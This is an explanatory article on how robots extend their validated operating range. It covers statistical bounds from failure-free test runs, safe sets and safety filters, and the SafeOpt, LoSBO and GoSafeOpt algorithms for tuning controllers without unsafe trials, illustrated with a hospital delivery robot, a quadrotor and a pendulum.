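# How robots extend their validated operating range, and the limits on what they may try while learning

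## Operating ranges, validation and safe exploration: the basic ideas

Engineers test a robot for particular tasks in particular conditions, but its work eventually takes it outside them, for example when a warehouse gets a new floor or a customer hands over a heavier parcel. The owner can keep the robot out of the new conditions, use it there with its existing behaviour, or change that behaviour, perhaps by letting the robot learn from its own attempts. Two bodies of research are relevant, one on how far old test results apply to new conditions and the other on how a robot can learn in new conditions without breaking something or hurting someone.

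Take a delivery robot that carries parcels along hospital corridors. It has passed its tests on dry floors at speeds of up to 1 metre per second. Cleaners now mop during its shift, and the hospital wants it to keep working on the wet floor. Someone has to decide three things:

- whether the robot may use its existing driving skill on the wet floor as it stands;
- what a changed skill must pass before anyone relies on it;
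- what the robot may try on the wet floor while it is still learning to drive there.

Operating range, validation and safe exploration are easily confused. A robot may be allowed to move slowly across wet tiles to gather data without being allowed to deliver parcels there at full speed. A skill can also pass its final test after the robot crashed a dozen times while learning it, so passing doesn't show that the training was safe.

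### Operating ranges and skills

A robot's operating range is the set of tasks and conditions its makers intend it to handle, including speeds, surfaces, objects, weather and places. For vehicles, the formal term is operational design domain. The term began in automotive safety, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it for machine-learning components in aviation. The same paper calls the concept poorly defined, since it can mean either the conditions engineers ideally expect or the ones they can specify. Limits on speed or position are fairly easy to write down, but "wet" is harder because it covers both a thin sheen of water and a film of detergent, and a tyre may grip very differently on each.

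*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what responsible robot deployment requires, rejects broad labels such as "indoor operation" for this reason. It calls for the boundary to specify the robot's configuration, tools, payload, workspace and closeness to people, among other things. By that standard, "dry floors at up to 1 metre per second" is incomplete because it leaves out the load and the slope.

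A robot's operating range is the set of conditions in which it is intended to work, and validation provides evidence that it can. The robot is validated for a condition once it has passed a test under that condition against a stated criterion.

The engineers usually test a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write it as u = π(x, r) in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, where x is the current state (such as position and speed), r is the target and u is the command to the motors. The policy may be a few lines of classical control or a large neural network. A skill is a reusable policy or program for one operation, such as driving down a corridor or opening a drawer. Adaptation is any change to a skill, policy or controller setting to suit new conditions, whether a technician lowers the speed cap by hand or a network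 retrains overnight.

The hospital may not be able to simply reuse the old skill, because learned skills have often performed much worse in tests when conditions changed. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collect results from simulated robot arms whose testers changed one or more conditions. Moving the camera cut one model's success rate from 95.3 to 16.8 percent. In another benchmark, which varied objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, models that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero. In a third, single changes reduced five models' success rates by 30 to 50 percent, and combined changes reduced them by at least 75 percent. The testers chose these changes to expose weaknesses, and a wheeled robot with a conventional controller may lose far less on a wet floor. But nobody could have predicted the drops from the original scores. The result on combined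 changes matters here because a wet floor both reduces grip and causes reflections in the camera image.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose the robot completes 60 dry-floor runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent, since a robot with any higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. For n runs:

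(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Gao and colleagues calculate that twenty clean runs give a bound of 13.9 percent and fifty give 5.8 percent. Claiming a failure rate below 5 percent takes sixty clean runs, and claiming one below 0.1 percent takes 3,000. At ten minutes a run, 3,000 runs require 500 hours of driving without a failure.

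The bound depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify learned policies, gives about 45 failure-free episodes as the requirement for "below 5 percent" at 90 percent confidence. One failure in the 60 runs raises the 95 percent confidence bound to about 7.7 percent, and the tester would need 93 runs with only that one failure to bring it back under 5 percent.

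Medicine has discussed this rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, and medicine's cautions also apply to robots. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a trial saw no side effects to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. If the delivery robot's log records only "parcel arrived", it will miss the trolley the robot clipped on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls such a run an "unsafe success" and counts it separately from a safe one.

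The runs must also be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robot tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so each job starts in the state the last one left. The paper warns that counting these jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. It calls for statistics that treat the whole run as the unit or allow for the dependence between jobs. Sixty deliveries made in one afternoon, on one set of tyres and in one freshly polished corridor, may provide much less evidence than sixty independent deliveries.

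The most important condition is that the failure rate is defined over a distribution of environments, so the bound applies only to the kinds of environments the test sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats each robot trial as a random draw from the environments of interest, and the resulting interval refers to those environments. A bound for one type of floor has to be calculated from the number of runs on that floor. If 20 of the 60 clean runs took place on carpet, the bound for carpet alone is 13.9 percent. No runs took place on wet floors, so the formula allows any failure rate there up to 100 percent, and even 3,000 runs on dry floors would not lower that limit.

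A skill validated under one condition therefore has to be justified again under a new one. Reusing a dry-floor skill on a wet floor requires either new trials there or another argument, such as one based on the physics of braking, that connects the dry-floor results to wet floors.

### Checking an adapted skill

Adapting to a wet floor can also invalidate earlier test results. The 60 clean runs tested the old policy, and a retrained network is a different policy that may have become worse on dry floors while it improved on wet ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists fine-tuning and online adaptation (learning during service) among the changes after which a claim of safe deployment can lapse. Under its scheme, small changes may need only targeted repeat tests, while a change to core behaviour may need a fresh evaluation of the whole system. Retraining the network is not a small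 change, but lowering the speed cap probably is, because the robot already drove at those speeds.

People usually produce adapted skills by trying many versions and keeping the one that does best, which can also make a skill look more reliable than it is. Suppose ten versions each fail on 10 percent of runs. Each has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 73 percent. Applying the 3/n rule to that version would then credit it with more than its record supports. Gao and colleagues warn of the same bias when researchers repeatedly pick the best saved version of a network on their test data. Choosing a version on one set of trials and testing it on new ones avoids this bias.

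### Why trial and error conflicts with safety

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves its policy by acting, receiving a score, and shifting towards actions that scored well. It has to try actions it would not otherwise choose, or it would never find better ones. One common method replaces the policy's choice with a random action a fixed fraction of the time. The problem, according to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), is that the learner must pick inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them. On the wet floor, the robot knows least about hard braking at full speed, so trying it would teach the robot the most but would also be the most likely to make it hit a wall.

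Much of the theory assumed that this problem did not exist. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that the standard guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that a learner can eventually get from any state to any other. This is true of a program playing a board game, which can always start again, but they wrote that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Their method restricts the learner to policies from which it can still get back, and favours exploration among those policies.

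Averages hide the same problem. A designer can assign a penalty to each collision and require the expected total to stay under a limit, but this guarantees nothing about any single run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the example of a delivery robot to show that a destroyed robot cannot recover. A hospital that owns one robot could therefore lose it permanently even if the average over many hypothetical robots is good.

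Safe exploration is the attempt to learn by trying new actions or settings without breaking a safety limit. The learner needs some prior knowledge or outside help to do this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves negative results for learners that explore a general environment with no prior knowledge of its dangers, and proposes leaving the exploration to a mentor. Most robotics work makes a milder assumption, that the robot begins with a small region where it is already safe.

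### Safe sets, confidence bounds and pessimism

That region is the safe set, meaning the settings, policies or states judged safe on present knowledge. A state is safe only if the robot will also stay within its limits afterwards. A robot one metre from a wall has broken no limit, but if it is moving too fast to stop, it will hit the wall. Control engineers therefore look for a forward invariant set, which a robot following its policy never leaves once it starts inside. Reachability analysis is one way to compute such sets.

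This example uses invented figures and a standard physics formula to show how the set can grow. Suppose the robot must always be able to stop within 0.3 metres. If we ignore reaction time, a robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor. On a dry floor with μ at 0.5, it stops from 1 metre per second in about 0.1 metres.

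Suppose a few gentle braking tests on the wet floor place μ between 0.1 and 0.4. These values are confidence bounds, the lowest and highest still plausible given the data so far. If μ were 0.25, the middle estimate, the robot would stop from full speed in 0.2 metres, and full speed would be allowed. Pessimism means judging an untried action by the worst outcome still consistent with the data. With μ at 0.1, the robot would need 0.51 metres to stop, so full speed is ruled out and the speed limit falls to 0.76 metres per second.

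The robot may now brake from any speed up to that limit, and it learns more about the floor from each stop. If the plausible range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.3, the worst-case stopping distance at full speed, 1 metre per second, becomes 0.25 metres. Full speed then enters the safe set without the robot having tried any speed that its data could not support. If the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.12, full speed stays forbidden.

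In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause describe the general procedure in much the same order: keep track of the states that satisfy the limit, find which of them the robot can safely reach, never leave that set, and gather data to enlarge it. Their bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for states the robot has not yet visited. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds that the robot must also avoid actions that would leave it stuck, even if they look harmless when taken.

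Pessimism slows learning and sometimes stops it altogether. If the early data cannot rule out a μ near zero, no speed counts as safe and the robot is not allowed to move. The bounds are also only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If grip on this floor falls as speed rises, for example, low-speed tests will make full speed look safer than it is. Even when every assumption holds, a 95 percent bound can be wrong.

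### Fallbacks and safety filters

A fallback is a controller, policy or stop procedure that engineers believe is safe and that the robot switches to when it nears a limit. For the delivery robot, the obvious fallback is to brake to a halt, although braking too hard on a wet floor can start a skid. Stopping can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or holding a load.

A safety filter is a separate layer that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a limit. Filters are usually designed to change the command as little as possible. One type, the predictive safety filter, first checks that the robot would still have a way to stay safe after the action. For example, if the command is to speed up, the filter checks that the robot could still brake in time from the resulting state, and if so, passes the command on unchanged.

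A filter lets a learning program propose unsafe commands that the robot never carries out. Schoellig and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning program to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, with part of the track forbidden. With a filter in place throughout training, the cart stayed out of the forbidden zones, and the program reached high scores after fewer attempts than the unfiltered version. However, the filter has to predict where each command will take the cart, and the mechanics of this textbook problem are well understood. For a robot on a wet floor, that kind of prediction is uncertain.

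### Where the limits come from

Several kinds of knowledge can set a limit, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Kind of knowledge | A limit it could set on the wet floor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Braking tests bound the floor's grip | They describe only the patches and speeds the robot tried |
| Physical models | Stopping distance grows with the square of speed | The formula may leave out an effect, such as grip that falls with speed |
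| Simulators | Virtual wet runs weed out policies that skid | The simulated water may not behave like water |
| Earlier policies | The dry-floor skill at a crawl serves as starting point and fallback | Its clean record comes from dry floors |
| People | A cleaner reports detergent near the lifts | The report may come late or not at all |
| Rules | The hospital caps speed near patients' doors | The robot must recognise where the rule applies |

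A cleaner's report and a site rule are examples of trusted information, which is knowledge from outside the robot's own trials that its designers let it rely on. In general, stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees, but the guarantees hold only if the assumptions are true. In the comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model needs almost no prior knowledge and has no built-in guarantee, while methods that assume something about the shape of the unknown function and the noise in the data can guarantee, with a stated probability, that the robot stays within limits.

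Simulators are appealing because virtual crashes do no damage, but Gao and colleagues name wet surfaces among the cases where a simulator's assumptions may fail. If the simulator and the safety filter take their friction value from the same table, they are not independent sources for it, and their agreement is not evidence that the value is right.

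## Tuning a quadrotor's controller without crashing it: SafeOpt

The delivery robot's safe set could grow because a formula linked speed to stopping distance, and only the friction was unknown. Engineers who tune a controller often have no such formula. They may not know how a setting will affect the robot's movement until they try it, and a bad setting can crash a flying robot. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) had a computer tune a real quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) while trying only settings that were very likely to be safe. They used a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues had published the same year, and were the first to use it on a real robot.

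### The controller and its two settings

The quadrotor was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and overhead cameras measured its movements. Its task was to move one metre along one axis and settle there within five seconds. The controller computed how far the drone should tilt:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

Here x is the position, r the target and v the velocity. The settings k₁ and k₂, called gains, determine how hard the drone pushes towards the target and how strongly it brakes, respectively. Separate controllers handled the other directions. The manufacturer's on-board software carried out the tilt command. The researchers did not know how that software worked, so they had no accurate model from which to calculate the best gains.

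The researchers scored each flight on how far the drone was from its target, how much it moved and tilted, and how much control effort it used. With the starting gains, −0.4 for both, the drone was stable but flew poorly. Lower gains made it unstable. The computer could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive values certain to cause a crash.

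Bayesian optimization is the usual method when only a few trials are practical. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to pick the next trial. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary version would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

### What a Gaussian process is

SafeOpt models the score with a Gaussian process. For every pair of gains, the model gives a mean, which is the best estimate of the score, and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true score might be from that estimate. Before the first flight, all pairs have the same mean and the same large standard deviation. Each flight provides information about the pair it used and about similar pairs, because the model assumes that a small change in the gains usually causes a small change in the score.

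A function called the kernel expresses this smoothness assumption as a correlation between scores. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a common one, the Matérn kernel, in which the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is

(1 + √3·d/ℓ) × e^(−√3·d/ℓ)

The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades, and they set it to 0.05. The table shows the effect of that choice if a single flight could measure the score exactly.

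| Distance from the tested gains | Correlation | Share of the original deviation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 99% |

One flight therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about gains 0.01 away but barely reduces it for gains 0.1 away. Measurement noise makes the reduction smaller in practice. A longer length scale would let the drone explore faster, but if the score changed over short distances, the model's uncertainty estimates would be far too low for settings nobody had flown.

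### The safe-set rule

SafeOpt judges each setting a by its lower confidence bound, which must not fall below a threshold:

lower bound = μ(a) − β·σ(a) ≥ threshold

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and β is the number of standard deviations subtracted as a precaution. The quadrotor experiment used β = 2.

If the threshold is 0.5, a setting with a mean of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.7, so the drone may fly it. A second setting with a mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.2 has a lower bound of 0.4, so the drone may not fly it, even though the best estimate is well above the threshold. If the drone then flies permitted settings nearby and the results cut the second setting's deviation to 0.1 without changing its mean, the lower bound rises to 0.6 and the setting joins the safe set.

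If the nearby flights had instead gone badly, lowering the mean to 0.65 and the deviation to 0.1, the bound would have been 0.45 and the setting would have stayed off limits.

For the quadrotor, the researchers set the threshold slightly below the starting controller's performance. If they had set it exactly at that level, the safe set would never have grown. Predictions for untested neighbours are uncertain, so a neighbour's lower bound would have been below the threshold unless the model already predicted that it would outperform the starting controller.

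### Choosing the next flight

SafeOpt considers two groups of settings among those that pass the test. Potential maximizers are settings that might be the best. A setting belongs to this group if its upper bound (the mean plus β deviations) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. Potential expanders are settings that might enlarge the safe set. To check a setting for this, the algorithm adds an imaginary flight at that setting to the data, with a score equal to its upper bound, and tests whether any forbidden setting would then pass.

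SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest gap between its bounds from the two groups combined. Suppose repeated flights have narrowed the score of the best setting to between 0.86 and 0.94, while a setting near the edge of the safe set has bounds of 0.52 and 0.80. The second setting cannot be the best, but a score of 0.80 there might bring a forbidden neighbour into the safe set. The drone flies it next because its gap is 0.28, compared with 0.08 for the best setting. Optimism in this step affects only which permitted setting comes next, because every candidate has already passed the pessimistic test.

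When the search ends, SafeOpt recommends the setting with the highest lower bound. This may not be the setting with the highest single score, because a lucky flight can produce a high score and the lower bound accounts for that.

### The thirty flights

The computer ran 30 experiments without human intervention. The first three used gains very close to the starting pair, to establish a small safe region. It then spread its trials more widely to enlarge the region, and finally tested gains close to the best ones. No tested setting scored below the threshold, and the drone did not crash.

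Berkenkamp and colleagues give no percentage for the improvement, but their flight plots show that the starting controller followed the one-metre change poorly, while the tuned one moved to the target quickly and smoothly. The result applies to that manoeuvre in a room with motion-capture cameras. They did not test the tuned gains in wind or with a payload.

The computer could change only the two gains, and the starting pair was the only one known to be safe. SafeOpt used the lower bound to check each new pair before flight. SafeOpt itself had no fallback during the five-second flight, so if the model had wrongly approved a pair, it could not have corrected the mistake until the flight ended.

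The method also relies on having few settings to tune. With two gains and 100 values for each, the computer has 10,000 pairs to check. Six gains with 100 values each would give a trillion combinations.

### A good score can still be unsafe

In the 2015 experiment, "safe" meant scoring above a threshold. This was reasonable because an unstable drone strays from its target and tilts a lot, and the score penalized both. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, showed how the same definition can fail. They tuned a more sophisticated controller and scored it only on how closely the drone followed its target position. Aggressive settings scored well because they moved the drone quickly, but they also amplified measurement errors. The safe set grew to include some of these settings, and the researchers aborted the experiment after a serious crash.

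They then measured safety separately from performance. They limited the drone's rotation rate to 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. A second Gaussian process modelled how far each setting stayed below this limit, and a setting had to pass the lower-bound test for both the limit and performance. This time the search stopped expanding before it broke either constraint. It improved performance by increasing the damping, which allowed a slightly faster response without excessive rotation.

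A tighter confidence bound would probably not have prevented the crash, because the score did not measure the danger. Even with perfect predictions of the score, SafeOpt could have classified a dangerous setting as safe. Someone has to identify what can go wrong and find a way to measure it before SafeOpt can avoid it.

### Contexts: from slow flight to fast flight

The later paper also used data from one condition to decide what the drone could try in another. A context is a condition the algorithm can measure but does not choose, such as battery level, weather or the speed an operator requests. The model treats the context as an extra input, and multiplies the correlation between two settings by the correlation between their contexts. Evidence from an earlier test therefore counts for less when its settings or context differ from those being considered.

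Suppose a setting has a mean of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.1 at low speed, which gives it a lower bound of 0.7. At high speed, where the drone has never flown, the same setting has a mean of 0.85 and a deviation of 0.2, so its bound is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. At medium speed the deviation is 0.15 and the bound is 0.55, so the drone may fly. If the medium-speed flights go as expected and reduce the high-speed deviation to 0.12, the high-speed bound rises to 0.61 and the drone may fly at high speed too.

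In the experiment, the drone followed a point moving around a circle with a radius of one metre. It had to keep its average (root-mean-square) tracking error within 0.2 metres and its rotation rate within 0.5 radians per second. The researchers first tuned the controller at 1 metre per second. They then repeatedly chose the highest speed at which at least one controller setting was safe according to the model, and continued tuning there. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking either limit. Going any faster would have broken the limit on tracking error.

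The best settings changed as the speed increased. At 1 metre per second, an aggressive controller followed the circle almost perfectly. At 1.8 metres per second, the motors were reaching their limits and the drone lagged behind the moving point. Aggressive settings became unsafe, so gentler ones did better.

The length scale for speed was 0.25 metres per second. If the speed kernel has the same shape as the one for the gains, results at 1 metre per second have a correlation of 0.48 with results at 1.25, but only 0.03 with results at 1.8. The original flights could hardly have justified jumping straight to the top speed, and most of the evidence for flying that fast came from flights at intermediate speeds.

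The guarantee for contexts holds only if every context the drone meets has at least one setting already known to be safe. If a context has none, the algorithm has to stop and request expert input. This condition is easy to meet for speed, because the researchers could raise the speed gradually between flights, but wind may jump from calm to strong. The model also treats the context as constant during a trial, so it does not cover a gust that arrives halfway through a flight. Later researchers have combined contexts with safe exploration on other machines, including a walking robot, described in the next section, whose gait is the context.

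### The smoothness bound that nobody knows

All of these results depend on β. If it is too small, the true score may lie below the supposed lower bound, and the drone may fly an unsafe setting that passed the test. Theory does supply a value. In the 2016 paper it is

β = B + 4σₙ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The user chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the bounds fail at any point in the search. The noise level σₙ can be estimated from repeated flights with the same gains, and γ, which measures how much information the trials could provide about the function, can be approximated from the kernel. B is harder to set. It is an upper limit on the unknown function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which is small for functions that vary gently relative to the kernel and large for those that vary sharply. To set B, the user needs to know how irregular the score function is before the drone has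 explored it.

Flight data do not solve the problem because, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains, a finite set of measurements generally gives only an underestimate of the norm. The standard calculation finds the smallest-norm function that passes through the measured points, but the true function may dip sharply between two of them.

Practitioners therefore tend to pick β themselves. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 in their conference paper on the quadrotor, but the workshop version of *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes a bound of three standard deviations for what appears to be the same experiment. Most applications of safe Bayesian optimization still use a constant such as 2 or 3, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

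Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial rather than that of the whole search. A normal distribution has about 2.3 percent of its probability more than two standard deviations below the mean. If each of 30 flights independently carried that full risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50 percent. Most flights carry less risk because their settings lie well inside the safe set, but 95 percent confidence in each bound is still a poor measure of the risk of a whole search.

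Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how much this matters in simulation. They generated 100 random functions with known norms and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β set to 2, the true function fell outside the confidence bounds for at least one input in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the same β was much less reliable for some functions than for others.

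A function can leave its bounds without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function. In two of the three versions, they calculated β with a newer, tighter formula and set δ to 1 percent.

| How they chose β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with a norm bound of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
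| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

The theory worked when its assumption was true. With a wrong norm, the formula allowed unsafe trials in about 13 percent of runs, although the user had asked for at most 1 percent.

These percentages do not apply to the quadrotor, because Fiedler and colleagues placed the threshold close to the function's average value, which probably made unsafe settings common. They also acknowledge that constants have worked in many real experiments. Still, the quadrotor's 30 successful flights are weaker evidence than they might seem. Each flight depended on the results before it, so together they count as one successful search. A method that failed in 28.6 percent of searches would still complete a single search without a violation 71 percent of the time. The 2026 review also cites 2019 work by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by wrong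 settings in the Gaussian process.

Choosing a very large B doesn't work well either, because the bounds become so wide that no new setting passes and the search gets stuck. Users also have no good way to tell what counts as large, because the norm does not correspond to anything engineers normally measure. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that need this bound.

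### Replacing the bound or estimating it

Researchers have responded in several ways, and each replaces the known norm with another assumption. Fiedler and colleagues proposed an algorithm called LoSBO, which uses a limit on the function's slope. If a measured score is y, the measurement error is at most E and the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, then a setting at distance d is safe whenever

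y − E − L·d ≥ threshold

Suppose the drone scores 0.9, the error is at most 0.05, the slope is at most 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Every setting within a distance of 0.175 is then safe. If the limits on error and slope are correct, an unsafe trial is impossible rather than just unlikely. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but no longer to determine which ones are safe, so users can adjust β freely to speed up the search.

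The weakness is that the slope limit may be wrong. If the true limit in this example were 4, a setting at distance 0.175 could have a score as low as 0.15. The original SafeOpt also used a slope limit, but Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it because it was one more number to choose and a wrong value could lead to unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues prefer it to the norm because engineers can at least reason about it using physics or a detailed simulation. They advise against estimating it from trials on the robot, since those trials would already have to be safe. Replacing the norm with a slope limit seems to be a bigger improvement for machines that engineers understand well than for a drone with unknown on-board software.

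In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to several safety constraints and used it to tune the controller that keeps a self-driving car on its planned path. Both the simulated car and the test vehicle stayed on the track and met the other safety constraints throughout tuning.

Others have kept the norm and tried to estimate it. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, calculate the norm of each and use one of the highest values as the bound. They repeat this after every trial, and the bound generally tightens as data accumulate. They also calculate separate bounds for small regions around the tested settings, so that a sharp change in the function far away does not make the search overcautious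 everywhere.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm fell below the true norm twice. On another function, whose true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when given a norm of 1, and when given 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the available trials. The new method found the best setting safely. It was then used to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright, and completed 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

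The guarantee is weaker than those results may suggest. With the values Tokmak and colleagues used, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, that the search includes no unsafe trial, and this bound itself holds with 99 percent confidence. The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the robot.

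*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) describes another way to estimate the norm. As data accumulate, the calculated norm rises towards the true one, and the method estimates the true norm from the rate at which the approximation error shrinks.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. The user specifies how to generate random functions that might describe the robot, and the computer adjusts each one to match the measurements. The lowest and highest values among these functions at each setting become the confidence bounds, and a theorem determines how many functions are needed. The functions may contain sudden jumps, which a standard Gaussian process handles badly and which real robots can produce, for example when a foot loses contact with the ground. The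 researchers tuned a real Furuta pendulum for 20 iterations and recorded no safety violation. However, the bounds are valid only if the robot's true function could have come from the same random generator, so if the user leaves out sudden jumps, the bounds will not account for them.

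## Reaching separate safe regions with a robot arm and a walking robot: GoSafeOpt

SafeOpt expands its safe set outwards from the edges, so it only reaches settings close to ones it has already classified as safe. If a band of unsafe settings lies in the way, it never finds the good settings on the other side.

Suppose a robot arm has a single stiffness setting and must follow a path close to a wall. The arm stays clear of the wall at settings from 0 to 2 and from 5 to 7, but hits it at settings in between. The best setting is 6, and the engineers know only that 1 is safe. SafeOpt tries 1.2, then 1.5, and continues towards 2. The arm passes closer to the wall each time, until the lower confidence bound for the next setting falls below the safety threshold. The safe set stops growing there, and SafeOpt recommends the best setting between 0 and 2.

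More trials would strengthen the evidence that 2.1 is unsafe but would reveal almost nothing about 5. With the quadrotor's kernel and a length scale of 0.5, results at 2 and 5 have a correlation below 0.001.

### Stepping in during a trial

SafeOpt needs strong evidence that a setting is safe before trying it, because it cannot intervene once the trial starts. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) dropped this requirement. A robot can measure its position and speed many times a second, which often leaves time to replace a bad setting before anything breaks. The computer can then try setting 6 without evidence that it is safe, as long as it has a fallback ready throughout the trial.

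GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state. It then starts the robot in other states, using settings predicted to be safe there, to learn which fallback works from each state. Finally, it tries settings outside the safe set and switches to a fallback if the robot reaches the edge of the states for which GoSafe has a learned fallback.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a real Furuta pendulum. They tuned two gains and required both the rod and the rotating arm to stay within 90 degrees of their target angles. After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials from other starting states, the computer began trying distant gains. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the first region had. The rod did not fall in any run.

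This safety required many trials. A rival method, which avoids settings that look risky but allows failures, found similarly good gains after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. On a sturdy laboratory pendulum, accepting those failures to finish sooner may be worthwhile. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also describes a compromise that lets the user allow a fixed number of failures.

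### Getting fallbacks from ordinary trials

GoSafe's search for fallbacks becomes impractical on more complicated robots because it divides the possible states into a grid. With ten values per variable, the grid has 1,000 states for three variables, a million for six and 10²⁴ for 24. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed both the search and the grid.

The GoSafeOpt algorithm gets its fallbacks from trials it would run anyway. If the arm completes a safe trial at setting 1, that setting becomes a fallback for every state the arm passed through. If another setting later brings the arm into one of those states, switching to setting 1 makes it repeat the rest of the safe trial. A trial with 100 recorded states therefore provides 100 pairs of a state and a fallback, however many variables describe each state.

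GoSafeOpt alternates between local and global exploration. During local exploration, it works like SafeOpt and records the states the robot visits. During global exploration, it searches outside the safe set, tries the setting whose safety is most uncertain, and monitors the robot during the trial.

Sukhija and colleagues varied the balance between local and global trials in a one-dimensional simulation with two separate safe regions. Rounds of five local trials worked better than rounds of ten because the computer reached the better region sooner. With only one local trial before up to ten global ones, the search got stuck at a poor setting.

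### When the fallback takes over

During a global trial, the robot will rarely pass through exactly the states it has recorded, so the computer has to decide how close is close enough. At each check, it looks for a recorded state that satisfies

m ≥ L × (d + Ξ)

Here m is the fallback's safety margin, such as the lower confidence bound on how close the arm came to the wall in its original trial, and d is the distance between the current state and the recorded one. L is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next check. If no recorded state passes, the computer switches to the fallback with the largest remaining margin, m − L × d.

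Suppose the margin is 0.30, L is 2 and Ξ is 0.02. The trial may continue while the arm is within 0.13 of the recorded state. If the distance is 0.14 at the next check, the fallback takes over with a margin of 0.02 left. The distance at that check cannot exceed 0.15, because the arm was within 0.13 at the previous check and can move at most 0.02 between checks. Even at 0.15, where the margin would be exactly zero, the fallback still works.

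This calculation is quick enough to run during a trial, since the computer already has the margins and only has to measure distances. However, like LoSBO, it relies on a slope limit, L. If L is too low, the arm could still hit the wall after the fallback takes over.

### Interrupted and completed trials

Suppose the computer tries setting 4 and the arm starts to swing towards the wall. The fallback brings the arm back. The computer stores the setting together with the state the arm was in when the fallback intervened, and does not try that setting again for now.

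The computer interrupts a trial when the arm reaches a state that the known fallbacks cannot be trusted to cover, which can happen even when the setting is safe. Setting 5.5 is safe in this example, but the computer might interrupt it because the arm takes an unfamiliar route. When later trials supply new fallbacks, the computer rechecks the stored state. If the state now passes, 5.5 can be tried again.

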